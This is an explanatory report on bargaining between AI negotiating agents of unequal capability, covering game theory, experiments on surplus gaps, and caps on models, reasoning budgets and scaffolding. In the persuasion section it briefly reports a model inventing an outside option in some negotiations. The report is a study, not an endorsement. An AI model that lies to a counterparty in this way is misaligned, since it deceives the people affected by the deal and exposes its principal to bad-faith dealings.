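# Negotiation between AI agents of unequal capability: caps, shared agents and procedural protections

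## What two agents bargain over and what a protocol fixes

In automated negotiation, software agents make and answer offers on behalf of people or firms, called their principals. Early systems exchanged offers in fixed formats, not ordinary language. Agents that run on large language models (AI systems that read and write text) can also argue, ask questions and bluff.

Two principals may come to the same negotiation with agents of very different quality, for instance because one has paid for a better model or more computation. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) discusses this as "agentic inequality": stronger agents may out-negotiate, persuade or exploit weaker ones. The paper adds that if an agent performs better with more computation, a principal may get a better negotiator by spending more during the negotiation. Whether negotiation rules can prevent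 this depends on what the agents are bargaining over and what the rules control.

### The parts of a negotiation

Suppose a seller will accept no less than $40 for a used camera, and a buyer will pay up to $80. These are their reservation prices, the worst price each would accept. The seller's is also called the cost, and the buyer's the value. Any price between the two leaves both better off. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard term for this range, the zone of possible agreement.

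The deal creates a surplus equal to the buyer's value minus the seller's cost, which here is $40. The price only determines how the two sides split it. At $60, each side gains $20; at $72, the seller gains $32 and the buyer $8. If the buyer's value were below the seller's cost, no price would benefit both, and the right outcome would be no deal.

A party's outside option is what it gets if the talks fail, such as a sale to somebody else. Private information is what only one side knows, and it usually includes that side's reservation price. An agent that does not know the other side's reservation price has to weigh the gain from demanding more against the risk of refusal, so some talks fail even though a deal would have helped both sides. Hammond and colleagues point out that these failures result from the parties' incentives rather than a lack of skill, so making agents more capable may not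 prevent them.

A protocol is the set of rules that determine who may say or offer what and when, and which actions are binding. In the protocol that Bergemann and colleagues built for language models, the seller posts a listing price, the buyer responds, and the two take turns for at most ten rounds, with at most three actions per turn. Agents use formal commands to make, accept or reject offers, or to quit, and nothing they write in messages is binding. The separate commands remove an ambiguity of free conversation, where a price that an agent mentions could be an offer, a hypothetical or a remark about the market.

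Small changes in such rules can move a lot of money. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989), a survey of the game theory of bargaining, starts with two people who divide a sum by alternating offers and who both dislike delay. If they are equally patient and can reply almost at once, they split the sum evenly. If one discounts the future at twice the other's rate, that person gets a third. In models where only one side may make offers, that side has all the bargaining power.

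Even the timing of a walkout matters. If a party can leave only after hearing and refusing an offer, the other side always gets a last chance to save the deal. If it can leave as soon as the other side refuses its own offer, as it could by hanging up the telephone, "this is my final offer" may become a believable threat. The game then has several equilibria (pairs of strategies in which neither party gains by changing only its own), and the threat works in some of them.

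### Capability, outside options and information

A principal can do well in a negotiation for reasons unrelated to its agent, such as having a better outside option. In the camera example, equally patient parties would settle at $60. If a second buyer offers the seller $50, the offer changes nothing, because the seller would gain $10 by accepting it and $20 by staying with the first buyer. If the second buyer offers $65, the first buyer has to match it, and the seller's gain rises to $25. This is because, as Binmore and colleagues report, an outside option affects the agreement only when it beats what its holder would have got by bargaining.

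Better information is a different advantage from bargaining skill. Hammond and colleagues give the example of a used car whose seller knows its condition better than the buyer does. The buyer cannot simply trust the seller's description, and so may refuse to buy even a good car. Hiring an inspector helps with this problem, but hiring a cleverer bargainer who also knows nothing about the engine may not.

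*Some Have a Talent for Bargaining and Some Don't* (Segev, David and Lazar, 2008) gives the clearest small model of better capability. Each buyer has a "bargaining talent", the number of offers the buyer can turn down before walking away, and each seller has a corresponding limit on how many offers to make. Delay does not reduce either side's payoff, and a buyer's talent is independent of how much the buyer values the object. Only the seller proposes prices, and the object costs the seller nothing.

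Suppose their prices are scaled to run from $0 to $100 and 40% of sellers have the higher talent. In one equilibrium, the seller opens at $100 and then drops to $50, which a low-talent buyer who values the object at $80 accepts. A high-talent buyer with the same value stays and gets it for $40. The $10 difference comes entirely from the ability to keep bargaining.

A capability gap between two AI agents is a difference in endurance and in how well they plan, infer, persuade and avoid errors. Planning includes choosing when to concede, and errors include accepting a price worse than one's own reservation price. What an agent works out from the other side's offers counts as part of its capability, while what its side knew before the talks counts as information. The protections compared in later sections target capability gaps. Even if a protocol removed such a gap entirely, a seller with a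 second buyer would still be in a stronger position than a seller without one.

### Measuring the surplus gap

The surplus gap is the part of the difference in the two sides' gains that comes from the capability gap. In symbols:

surplus gap = (S − W) − (S₀ − W₀)

S and W are the average gains of the principals with the stronger and the weaker agent. S₀ and W₀ are what the same principals would gain at parity (with equally capable agents), if reservation prices, outside options, information and the protocol all stayed the same. A failed negotiation counts as zero gain when neither side has an outside option. The parity gains are subtracted because equally capable agents need not get equal amounts. For example, a rule that favours sellers would also favour them at parity, so that part of the difference is not due to the stronger agent.

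*The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) gives another benchmark, which needs no trial with equal agents. The Nash bargaining solution is the agreement that maximizes the product of the two parties' gains, each measured against having no deal. When the parties can settle in money, and an extra dollar matters about as much to each of them at any price in the range, both gain the same amount. For the camera, each gains $20, because 20 × 20 is larger than 32 × 8 or the product for any other split.

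The split is even because Nash assumed bargainers "equal in bargaining skill" and required that a symmetrical situation have a symmetrical outcome. Before Nash, as Binmore and colleagues recount, economists tended to think that the outcome depended on a vague "bargaining ability". Nash also assumed that each bargainer fully knows the other's preferences, but agents with private reservation prices lack this knowledge.

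The choice of benchmark can change the answer a good deal. Bergemann and colleagues ran negotiations among five language models from 2025, including pairings of a model with itself. When OpenAI's o3 bought from DeepSeek-V3, the buyer took 61.8% of the surplus on average and the seller 38.2%, a difference of 23.6 percentage points. The surplus gap in that one pairing comes out three ways:

| Benchmark | Buyer's share | Seller's share | Surplus gap in the o3 buyer's favour |
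|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split (Nash) | 50.0% | 50.0% | 23.6 points |
| DeepSeek-V3 on both sides | 48.5% | 51.5% | 26.6 points |
| o3 on both sides | 32.3% | 67.7% | 59.0 points |

Two o3 agents split the surplus very unevenly because the protocol lets the seller name the first price, and o3 as a seller opened at about three times its cost on average. "Parity" therefore needs a stated capability level. Parity at the weaker agent's level shows roughly what would happen if the stronger agent were limited to that level, and parity at the stronger agent's level shows roughly what would happen if the weaker agent were raised to it. The equal split ignores the seller's built-in advantage, so it understates the gap when the stronger agent is buying, as here, and would overstate it when the stronger agent is selling.

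Parity is the better benchmark when someone has tested the equal pair. Otherwise, the equal split is a reasonable substitute if the rules treat both roles alike. These percentages cover only negotiations that ended in a valid deal, so they leave out what either side lost when talks broke down.

### The example sale

The example sale lets the camera's cost and value vary, because a single known pair of figures would be too easy a test. Anyone who knew both could order a sale at $60. Instead, the seller's cost and the buyer's value are each equally likely to lie anywhere between $0 and $100, independently of each other. Each side knows its own figure and only the range of the other's. Neither has anyone else to trade with, so neither gains if there is no deal. Apart from the scale in dollars, this is the standard case analyzed in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite,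 1983).

If every worthwhile trade happened, the average surplus would be $16.67. To see why, fix the buyer's value at some amount v:

1. The seller's cost is below v with probability v/100.
2. When it is below v, it is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to v, so it averages v/2, and the surplus also averages v − v/2 = v/2.
3. A buyer with value v therefore brings an average surplus of (v/100) × (v/2) = v²/200, counting the cases without a trade as zero.
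4. The average of v² over all values from 0 to 100 is 10,000/3, or about 3,333. Divided by 200, that gives $16.67.

A shorter calculation gives the same answer. The buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost half the time, and when it does, the average difference is a third of the range, or $33.33. The average possible gain per negotiation is therefore half of $33.33, or $16.67, which would be about $8.33 for each side if split evenly.

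No protocol can deliver all of the available surplus to parties who keep their own figures private. A buyer who values the camera at $80 has a reason to act as if it were worth less, the seller has a reason to act as if it were worth more, and some trades with a small surplus fall through. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that this loss is unavoidable if both parties play equilibrium strategies, either may refuse to take part, and no outsider contributes money. Under any protocol that meets these conditions, the trades that happen in the example sale must have an average surplus of at least $50. If all the worthwhile trades happened, that average would be only $33.33, so some of them must fail. To make all of them possible, an outsider would have to contribute an average of at least $16.67 per negotiation, which is as much as the trades would yield per negotiation.

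This limit holds for perfectly rational bargainers, however capable. A capability gap adds a separate problem. Suppose the stronger agent acts for the seller, and the seller gains $10 on average while the buyer gains $4. Equally capable agents would earn the same under rules that treat both roles alike, so the surplus gap is $6. The total of $14 is also $2.67 short of the maximum. The gap and the shortfall have to be read together, because a rule that blocked every sale would reduce the gap to zero but leave both principals with nothing.

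Protections against a surplus gap either make the agents equal or leave them unequal and change the protocol so that extra capability earns less. The first kind includes capability caps, which limit the model, compute or reasoning an agent may use; upgrades, which give the weaker side a better agent; and shared agents, which act for both sides under published rules. The second kind includes sealed bids, stages that allow only certain kinds of message, a rule that no offer becomes final until the other side has made its own, and a period after agreement in which a party may withdraw.

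## How a capability gap becomes a surplus gap

A stronger agent can gain from its own search among offers, inference, endurance and persuasion, or from the weaker agent's mistakes. Each protection blocks only some of these sources of gain. For instance, a ban on free-form messages does not help an agent that miscalculates whether a contract loses money.

### A market for real goods

The test closest to everyday trade is Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). In December 2025, the AI company recruited 69 employees, gave each $100 to spend, and had its language model, Claude, interview them about what they wanted to buy or sell and at what prices. Claude agents then listed the items, haggled and closed deals on the company's messaging system without human involvement.

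Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. In two of them, Claude Opus 4.5, then its strongest model, represented everybody. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. The employees exchanged their goods based on the deals made in one of the all-Opus markets, where the agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

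Participants were randomly assigned Opus or Haiku, so differences between the two groups should come from the models rather than the people. Opus users completed about two more deals each. Anthropic also compared prices for the 161 items that sold in at least two of the markets. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Each difference was about an eighth of the average price of $20.05.

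A change in price changes the surplus gap by twice as much, because one side gains what the other loses. If two Opus agents would have agreed on $20, giving the buyer Haiku instead raises the price to about $22.45. The seller is $2.45 better off and the buyer $2.45 worse off, so the surplus gap is $4.90.

The true effect may be smaller, because the agents chose their own trades. Although Anthropic assigned the models at random, Opus agents may have found better opportunities as well as haggling better. The difference between $24.18 for sales from Opus to Haiku and $18.63 for sales between two Opus agents is larger, but that comparison does not control for which items were sold.

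Several other results were not statistically significant. An item was 6.6 percentage points more likely to sell with an Opus agent, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. Of the 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that chance could easily produce. Instructions to bargain aggressively had no significant effect either. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also named higher asking prices, and the difference shrank to about $1 after Anthropic adjusted for this.

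Participants also rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Anthropic suggests that people with weaker agents may not realize they are losing out. The ratings are weak evidence for this, because if the ends of the scale stood for buyer and seller, unfairness to Haiku buyers and unfairness to Haiku sellers would cancel out in the average. However, participants saw their results from all four markets before answering, while an ordinary customer would see only one result and have even less chance of noticing a disadvantage.

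### Controlled pairings

Project Deal measured prices but not each side's gain, and the agents could choose whom to trade with. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) measured each side's gain and did not let agents choose their partners, in 9,840 negotiations among nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A seller makes a product for $30 a unit, and a buyer resells it for $60. They negotiate a quantity and a total payment over at most ten rounds, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. Only the buyer knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40.

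Liang and Xu paired OpenAI's flagship GPT-5.2 with the smaller GPT-5-mini in both roles, and compared the results with negotiations between two copies of each model:

| Seller | Buyer | Seller's share | Buyer's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 62.1% | 37.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-mini | 58.1% | 41.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5-mini | 64.8% | 35.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5.2 | 47.7% | 52.3% |

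GPT-5.2, the stronger model, did better in both roles. When it sold, the surplus gap was 5.4 points measured against two copies of GPT-5.2 and 13.4 points against two copies of GPT-5-mini. When it bought, the gaps were 28.8 and 20.8 points, respectively. Averaged over the two roles, the gap was 17.1 points with either benchmark, because the seller's built-in advantage, visible in both equal pairs, cancels out. A tester who runs a mixed pair in both roles can therefore measure the average gap without also testing equal pairs. In dollars, GPT-5.2 earned an average of about $878 per negotiation over the two roles, and GPT-5-mini about $621.

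*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) also found a wider gap when the weaker agent was the seller, in simulated sales of electronics, vehicles and property. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost, and the buyer had a budget. When DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest models they tested, acted for both sides, the buyer got 6.1% off the retail price. Replacing the buyer's agent with one of three weaker models raised the average payment by only 1% to 2%, while replacing the seller's agent instead lowered it by about 7% to 14%.

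These percentages understate the seller's loss, because the seller still has to cover the wholesale cost. If that cost is 80% of the price, a 14% lower price removes about 70% of the seller's profit.

The difference between the roles partly follows from the setup. Two copies of DeepSeek-R1 settled close to the retail price, so a weak buyer that refused to pay more than retail had little left to lose, while a weak seller could drop its price as far as cost. In Project Deal, which had no published retail price, capability mattered almost equally for buyers and sellers.

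### Search and inference

Better search mainly increased the total surplus captured. When each model bargained with a copy of itself, the three flagship models in Liang and Xu's study captured 98.9% of the available surplus, while the three in the weakest tier, which they call baseline models, captured 91.0%. The flagships took 3.25 rounds, compared with 2.75 for the baseline models. Liang and Xu's explanation is that more capable agents keep proposing and rejecting until they find better terms, while weaker ones settle for an early offer that looks good enough.

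This helps both sides when a contract has several terms, such as price and quantity, because choosing the right quantity leaves more money to divide. The example camera sale has only a price. An agent can search for the highest or lowest price the other side will accept, but it can't make the camera worth more by writing a better contract.

Knowing what the other side wants helps current agents less than one might expect. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026), two copies of the model Qwen3-235B negotiated a car purchase with ten terms, including price, delivery and warranty. In some trials, one agent received a ranked list of the other's priorities. The agents' written reasoning showed that they understood these priorities early on. Yet when only the seller had the list, the buyer's result improved and the seller's got worse. The seller used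 what it knew to accommodate the buyer and did not ask for enough in return.

The experiment concerned priorities rather than reservation prices. An agent may profit more easily if it knows the other side's exact limit, and often it does not have to infer that limit. Zhu and colleagues found that some buyers revealed their budgets when the seller asked, although they had been instructed to avoid this. The sellers then aimed for the disclosed figure, which in some cases was above the retail price, and the buyers accepted.

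Sellers' agents also reveal their limits. In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) simulated a house sale in which the seller would accept $225,000 and the buyer would pay $235,000. They tested four small OpenAI models as sellers, and three often disclosed their lowest acceptable price early. Buyers' agents can lose surplus the same way. If a seller's cost is $40 and the buyer's agent reveals that the buyer values the item at $80, the seller can demand $79, which would leave the buyer $1 of the $40 surplus.

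The opening offer may matter more than anything the agents infer. In *The Illusion of Rationality*, Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025) had models sell to copies of themselves and compared the seller's first price with the final one. The rank correlation between the two prices, where 1 would mean the same order, was 0.78 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of this could be an artefact, because they rescaled both prices by the same cost and value in each game, which alone can make two numbers move together. But Cosentino and colleagues found that the final agreement depended much more on the first proposed price than on the agents' assigned preferences. If the first price has this much influence, an agent can gain a good deal by opening high.

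### Holding out

The GPT-5.2 seller reached agreement with GPT-5-mini after 2.46 rounds on average, against 2.03 when the roles were reversed. Liang and Xu attribute GPT-5.2's higher profit to this willingness to delay. Pairings of models from different companies followed a similar pattern. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, which did poorly as a seller, sold within 2.2 to 2.4 rounds, but when GPT-5.2 or Google's Gemini-3-Pro sold to it, agreement took 4.1 to 4.7 rounds. Holding out longer resembles the bargaining talent in the model by Segev and colleagues, where a buyer who can refuse more offers gets a lower price. The round counts do not prove that holding out caused the higher profit, since an extreme opening offer would also lengthen the talks.

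Liang and Xu set each agent's endurance directly in the prompt by giving it a discount factor, the fraction of a deal's value that remains after each round of delay. An agent with a factor of 0.9 loses 10% of the remaining value each round, and one with 0.4 loses 60%. Both agents knew both factors. In the negotiations between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, the buyer took about 67% of the surplus when its factor was 0.9 and the seller's was 0.4, and about 26% when the factors were swapped. That difference of about 40 points is more than twice the 17-point difference from swapping the models.

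The agents still responded less than theory predicts. Across all nine models in equal pairs, buyers got 71% and 40% in these two situations. Fully rational bargainers would have given them about 91% and 13%.

Liang and Xu also report that patience accounts for 90% of the explained variation in the buyer's share and capability for only 8%. These figures cannot show the effect of a capability gap, because they come from negotiations between two copies of the same model. All the factors together also explained only 15% of the variation.

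The prompt states the agent's patience as a number, so a principal can give a figure that differs from the true one. When the true figure was 0.9, meaning that waiting reduced the deal's value only slightly, every seller model did best on average with the true figure, but five of the nine buyer models earned more when the prompt understated their patience. A GPT-5-mini buyer gained about $234 per negotiation, after allowing for delay, when the prompt gave 0.7. Agreements came somewhat sooner at that setting, which may be the reason. When the true figure was 0.7, seven of the nine seller models did better with a prompt that gave 0.9.

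These gains depend on the other agent believing the stated figure, and Liang and Xu did not test what happens if both principals exaggerate. Still, the setting costs nothing and works with any model. Limiting which models the parties may use would not stop a principal from choosing this setting, and the side with the weaker model could use it to recover some of its loss.

The weak effect of aggressive instructions in Project Deal need not contradict this, because those instructions mostly concerned the agents' manner. The discount factor, by contrast, changed what each agent was trying to maximize and gave the other side information about what to expect.

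### Persuasion

There is little evidence that stronger agents win by persuasion. When Liang and Xu removed messages and allowed only numerical offers, five of the nine models showed no detectable change in how they split the surplus, and the differences between companies persisted. But each model was again negotiating with a copy of itself, so any persuasive skill was equal on both sides. A fair test would remove messages from negotiations between a strong and a weak agent and measure how much of the gap disappeared.

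Agents can also use messages to lie. Shah and colleagues found that OpenAI's o4-mini invented an outside option in 7% of its negotiations, compared with 3% for human negotiators in the same house sale. They did not measure whether lying got it a better price.

### The weaker agent's own errors

Liang and Xu told every agent to reject contracts that would lose money. Flagship models never accepted one when bargaining with copies of themselves, and middle-tier models accepted one in 0.6% of cases. In the baseline tier, 19.2% of agreements lost money for one party. Nearly all the failures came from GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, two older models that do not write out reasoning before they answer. Their failure rates were 36.2% and 20.0%, compared with 2.9% for Gemini-2.5-Flash, a baseline model that does reason first.

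In one of these errors, a buyer's agent offered $2,400 for 40 units and wrote that this allowed a small profit. It could expect to resell them for only $2,160.63, so its principal stood to lose $239.37. The units cost the seller $1,200 to make, so the expected surplus was $960.63. Forty units was the best quantity for this buyer, so the error didn't reduce the surplus. But at the offered price the seller would make a profit of $1,200, which is the whole surplus plus $239.37 of the buyer's money.

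A stronger counterpart needs no skill to benefit from such an error, and equally capable agents can make it too. The error also has a simpler remedy than the other channels do, because a calculation outside the language model can check a contract against the principal's limit before the agent accepts it.

Zhu and colleagues found similar failures in consumer sales. Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its buyer's budget in 11.8% of cases and GPT-3.5 in 6.3%, while the DeepSeek models and newer OpenAI models did so in at most 3%. In some tests the budget was below the seller's cost, so the right result was no sale, but weak agents often had trouble walking away. Stronger models made other errors too. Across all models, the average discount was nearly 9 points smaller for buyers with the largest budgets than for those with the smallest, because the agents tended to accept the first price they could afford.

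An agent may also fail to use its principal's advantages, in which case even a good outside option is worth little. Shah and colleagues varied the two sides' outside options and time pressure across six versions of the house sale. Sellers in a weak position still opened with very high prices, and several buyers conceded more when they were in a strong position. With full details of the house, GPT-4o-mini settled at a median of $225,000, the seller's minimum, in all six versions.

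### Whether general rankings predict who gains

The clearest evidence against a simple ranking comes from flagships of different companies. Liang and Xu paired three of them in both roles, so the gap averaged over the roles can be calculated in the same way as for the two OpenAI models:

| Pairing | Who gained | Gap averaged over both roles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini | GPT-5.2 | 17.1 points |
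| Gemini-3-Pro and Qwen3-Max | Gemini-3-Pro | 17.8 points |
| Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5.2 | Gemini-3-Pro | 11.3 points |
| GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max | GPT-5.2 | 7.3 points |

Flagship models from different companies can be as unequal as a flagship and a smaller model from the same company. Gemini-3-Pro's opening offers typically gave it 82% to 92% of the surplus, while Qwen3-Max as a seller tended to add a modest margin to its cost.

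Liang and Xu conclude that a model's provider is a better predictor than its capability rank of which side gains. Their experiments never paired a smaller model from one company with a flagship from another, so they support only the narrower claim that models of nominally equal rank can bargain very differently. If capability includes skill at bargaining, as it does here, Gemini-3-Pro was the more capable agent, and there was a capability gap despite the equal ranks. This gap is a problem for any rule that uses a model's tier or its score on general tests to decide whether two agents are equal.

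Ríos and colleagues found the same problem with models from 2025. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini have similar scores on general benchmarks, but the smaller model earned much less in negotiations. Claude 4.5 Sonnet was the second-best seller of the six models they tested but a poor buyer. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to earn more than its opponents in both roles.

Shah and colleagues conclude that better models do not negotiate better, but they compared four small models from one company, each bargaining with itself. If two copies of a model agree on a low price, the model could be a good buyer or a bad seller, so the test cannot show which of two models would get the better deal against each other.

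Over a wide range of models, capability does predict gains. In *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues ran more than 5,000 games with over 30 models and ranked the models by LMArena score, which is based on people's votes on pairs of answers. As capability rose, agents produced more value together, but the stronger agents extracted more from the weaker ones. Play shifted from fair to exploitative within the range of leading models. Extra reasoning before each answer did not reliably improve results.

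Zhang and colleagues found that outcomes were more stable under capability gaps when agents bargained over a treaty than when they divided items or agreed on a shared budget. A Princeton senior thesis of the same name, *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (2026), however, reports the strongest signs of exploitation in treaty bargaining and item division. For both games, its benchmark for a fair outcome is the Nash bargaining solution. Another version of *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* adds that results no longer improve steadily with capability when the agents' interests conflict sharply.

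The main pairings in Project Deal and in Liang and Xu's experiments used models from 2025, which newer ones have since replaced. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) includes several later models that buy from suppliers while running a simulated business. Newer versions were not reliably better bargainers. On honest deals that it closed, Claude Opus 4.6 kept 64.9% of the bargaining range for the buyer, while Opus 4.7 kept 81.1% and Opus 4.8 kept 66.2%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 66.0%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash kept 77.7%. Each model faced the benchmark's own suppliers, so the scores do not measure the gap between two of these models bargaining against each other.

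### Worse off in dollars or only in share

In Liang and Xu's experiments, facing a stronger model left the weaker side with less money, because the total surplus did not grow enough to make up for its smaller share. When GPT-5.2 replaced GPT-5-mini as the seller, the GPT-5-mini buyer's share fell from 41.9% to 35.2%, so the total would have had to grow by 19% for the buyer to keep the same number of dollars. When GPT-5.2 replaced GPT-5-mini as the buyer, the GPT-5-mini seller's share fell from 58.1% to 47.7%, and the total would have had to grow by 22%. Pairs with the same model on both sides already captured 96.1% of the available surplus on average, which left almost no room for growth. Mixed pairs captured 96.8%, a difference that could be due to chance.

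The captured surplus has more room to grow when the weaker agent is very weak. Two copies of GPT-4o-mini captured only 84.6% of the available surplus, because some talks failed and others ended in poor terms. If they had split it evenly, each side would have received 42.3% of the available surplus. A stronger opponent that recovered all the lost surplus could therefore take up to 57.7% without leaving the weaker side worse off. None of these experiments paired GPT-4o-mini with a flagship, so it is unclear how much of the lost surplus the flagship would have recovered or how much it would have kept.

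In the example sale, suppose again that the seller has the stronger agent and gains $10 on average, while the buyer gains $4. If two weak agents would have earned $6 each, the buyer is $2 worse off. But if two weak agents would have let so many good sales fail that each earned only $3, the buyer is $1 better off, even though its share of the total gain has fallen from half to 29%. Limiting the seller's agent to the buyer's level would close the gap in both cases, but in the second it would cost the buyer $1 and the seller $7.

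## Making the negotiators equal by capping, matching or upgrading

The most direct response to a capability gap is to remove it before the talks begin. A platform can cap the stronger agent, upgrade the weaker one, or leave both as they are and let each negotiate only with agents of similar capability. None of these methods changes the protocol, so they don't remove advantages that come from the rules, such as the seller's right to name the first price.

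### What a cap can limit

A model cap restricts both parties to an approved list of models, or to models below a certain size or test score. It does not restrict the model's reasoning time, prompts or tools.

A reasoning budget limits how many tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes) a model may use to think before it answers. If the budget applies to each agent separately, a principal can get around it by running more agents. In *Agentic Inequality*, Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2026) treat the number of agents as a separate source of advantage, alongside their availability and quality. They report that several limited agents can outperform one better agent, particularly when the agents run on different models. Near-identical agents add much less to each other's work.

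A cap on total compute closes this loophole because it covers all the agents and tools that one side uses. But it is the hardest cap to define, since somebody has to decide whether work done before the negotiation counts.

A time cap limits how long an agent may take over each answer or over the whole negotiation. Both sides can check compliance with a clock, but the cap favours whoever has faster hardware. In ten seconds, an agent that generates 50 tokens a second can think for 500 tokens, while one that generates 500 a second can think for 5,000. A limit on the number of rounds avoids this problem, but it lets whoever makes the last permitted offer present it as take-it-or-leave-it.

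### Whether less reasoning means less extraction

A reasoning budget narrows the surplus gap only if an agent that thinks less also takes less from the other side. Bargaining experiments give little support for that assumption.

Liang and Xu ran GPT-5.2 against itself at three levels of reasoning effort, with 240 negotiations at each level:

| Effort of both agents | Rounds | Surplus captured | Surplus captured after the cost of delay | Buyer's share |
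|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2.95 | 97.2% | 70.7% | 41.4% |
| Medium | 2.68 | 98.2% | 76.9% | 37.9% |
| High | 2.53 | 97.7% | 78.5% | 36.5% |

With more effort, the agents agreed sooner and lost less value to delay. The buyer's share fell by about five points between low and high effort, but this could be due to chance (p = 0.11).

The experiment shows that a common budget would slow down two equal agents and leave the split between them roughly unchanged. Because both agents always had the same effort setting, it does not show how much an agent gains by thinking longer than its opponent. A direct test would pair a high-effort copy of GPT-5.2 with a low-effort copy, with each copy playing both roles.

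Zhang and colleagues came closer to testing this question by varying token budgets, among other measures of capability. Larger budgets did not reliably lead to better deals.

The budget can matter a great deal in bidding. Khaleti, Tavakoli and colleagues (2026), in *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?*, tested six small open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. Each model was given an item's value to it and five or seven possible bids, each with an estimated chance of winning. The best bid has the highest expected profit, which is the chance of winning times the difference between the item's value and the bid. For an item worth $80, a $50 bid with a 50% chance of winning yields $15 on average, more than a $40 bid with a 30% chance ($12) or a $60 bid with a 65% chance ($13).

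A calculator finds the best bid on these estimates every time. The researchers therefore measured how much of the calculator's lead over the same model without any reasoning each model recovered as its budget grew. These are the results for four of the models, with chances of winning based on eBay prices:

| Model | 256 tokens | 768 tokens | Free to stop within 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 15% | 42% | 91% |
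| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | −9% | 85% | 99% |
| Qwen3-4B | 8% | 72% | 100% |
| Qwen3-14B | 8% | 72% | 100% |

Small budgets barely helped, because the models worked through the bids one at a time and had not finished when the budget ran out. Wrong answers tended towards the highest bid on the menu. Model size mattered surprisingly little, as Qwen3-4B recovered as much as the larger Qwen3-14B.

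The bidders had no live opponent, so the experiment shows that a tight budget causes mistakes but doesn't show that a generous one lets an agent extract more from an opponent. It still suggests a way to reconcile the results. An agent may need a minimum number of tokens to finish its calculations and gain little from any beyond that. GPT-5.2 at low effort may have been above this minimum. If so, a loose cap would barely affect the surplus gap, and a tight one would add errors on both sides.

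More thinking has limited benefit partly because training fixes much of an agent's bargaining style, including how high it opens and how fast it concedes. Liang and Xu paired flagship models from different companies, all at medium effort, and still found gaps of 7 to 18 points. An agent may also fail to use what it learns by thinking more, as the car seller in Cosentino and colleagues' experiment failed to use its knowledge of the buyer's priorities.

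A principal can also work out a strategy before the talks begin. In the example sale, suppose the seller's cost is $40 and the seller can make only one offer, which the buyer must accept or refuse. At a price p, the buyer accepts with probability (100 − p)/100 and the seller gains p − 40, so the seller's average gain is:

(p − 40) × (100 − p)/100

The average gain is highest, at $9, when the price is $70, halfway between the $40 cost and $100. For any other cost, the best price is also halfway between the cost and $100. The seller can put this rule into the agent's instructions in one line, and the agent then needs almost no reasoning during the sale. An agent that instead added 10% to its cost would ask for $44 and gain $2.24 on average.

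More complicated negotiations have no such simple formula, but preparation still matters. Liang and Xu describe a competition run by Vaccaro and colleagues (2026), in which 286 people wrote prompts for negotiating agents. Across 182,812 negotiations, the strategy in the prompt was a central influence on the results. They also cite Imas and colleagues (2025), who gave people the same model and found that their results still varied considerably. Two agents with the same model and reasoning budget can therefore be unequal.

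### What a model cap changes

Capping the model each side can use can equalize the skills that come from training. For instance, limiting both sides to GPT-5-mini would remove the 17-point gap between it and GPT-5.2. But the cap can also shift money between buyers and sellers.

Liang and Xu tested three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, each against itself. The buyer's share of the surplus was 63.1% with the 14-billion-parameter model, 66.8% with the 32-billion one and 91.4% with the largest, Qwen3-Max. Capping both sides at the smallest size instead of using Qwen3-Max would have moved about 28 points from buyers to sellers. With OpenAI's models, the effect of a cap depended on the product's resale price. At $60, buyers got 39.8% with GPT-4o-mini on both sides and 37.9% with GPT-5.2 on both sides. At $120, which tripled the profit margin, they got 67.1% and 40.7%, respectively. A cap at the level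 of GPT-4o-mini would have made little difference at $60 and moved 26 points to buyers at $120.

These shifts would even out for somebody who buys as often as they sell, but not for a shop's customers, who are always buyers. Whoever sets a cap would therefore need to test the capped agents in the kind of deal the cap will govern.

A model cap also leaves out the scaffolding, meaning the prompts, memory and tools around the model. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on cases from a business school's negotiation course, each with and without a scaffold that tracked both sides' interests and planned each round. In one case, two copies of the same model negotiated a job offer with several terms. The scaffold raised the share of the possible joint surplus they captured from 75.4% to 86.0% for Gemini-2.5-Flash and from 80.0% to 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.5, but only from 96.0%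 to 97.0% for GPT-5. Pairs of students averaged 87.4%.

Zhu, Cui and colleagues conclude that scaffolding narrows the gaps between models, which fits their results for the joint surplus but not for how different models divided it. Without scaffolds, the models' average shares ranged from 40.3% for ERNIE-4.5 to 58.2% for GPT-5. With scaffolds on both sides, they ranged from 37.0% for o4-mini-high to 60.3% for GPT-5, and the standard deviation across the 13 models rose from 5.1 to 6.0 points. ERNIE-4.5 and Grok-3-mini each gained 6.5 points, while GPT-4.1 lost 5.3 and o4-mini-high lost 4.4.

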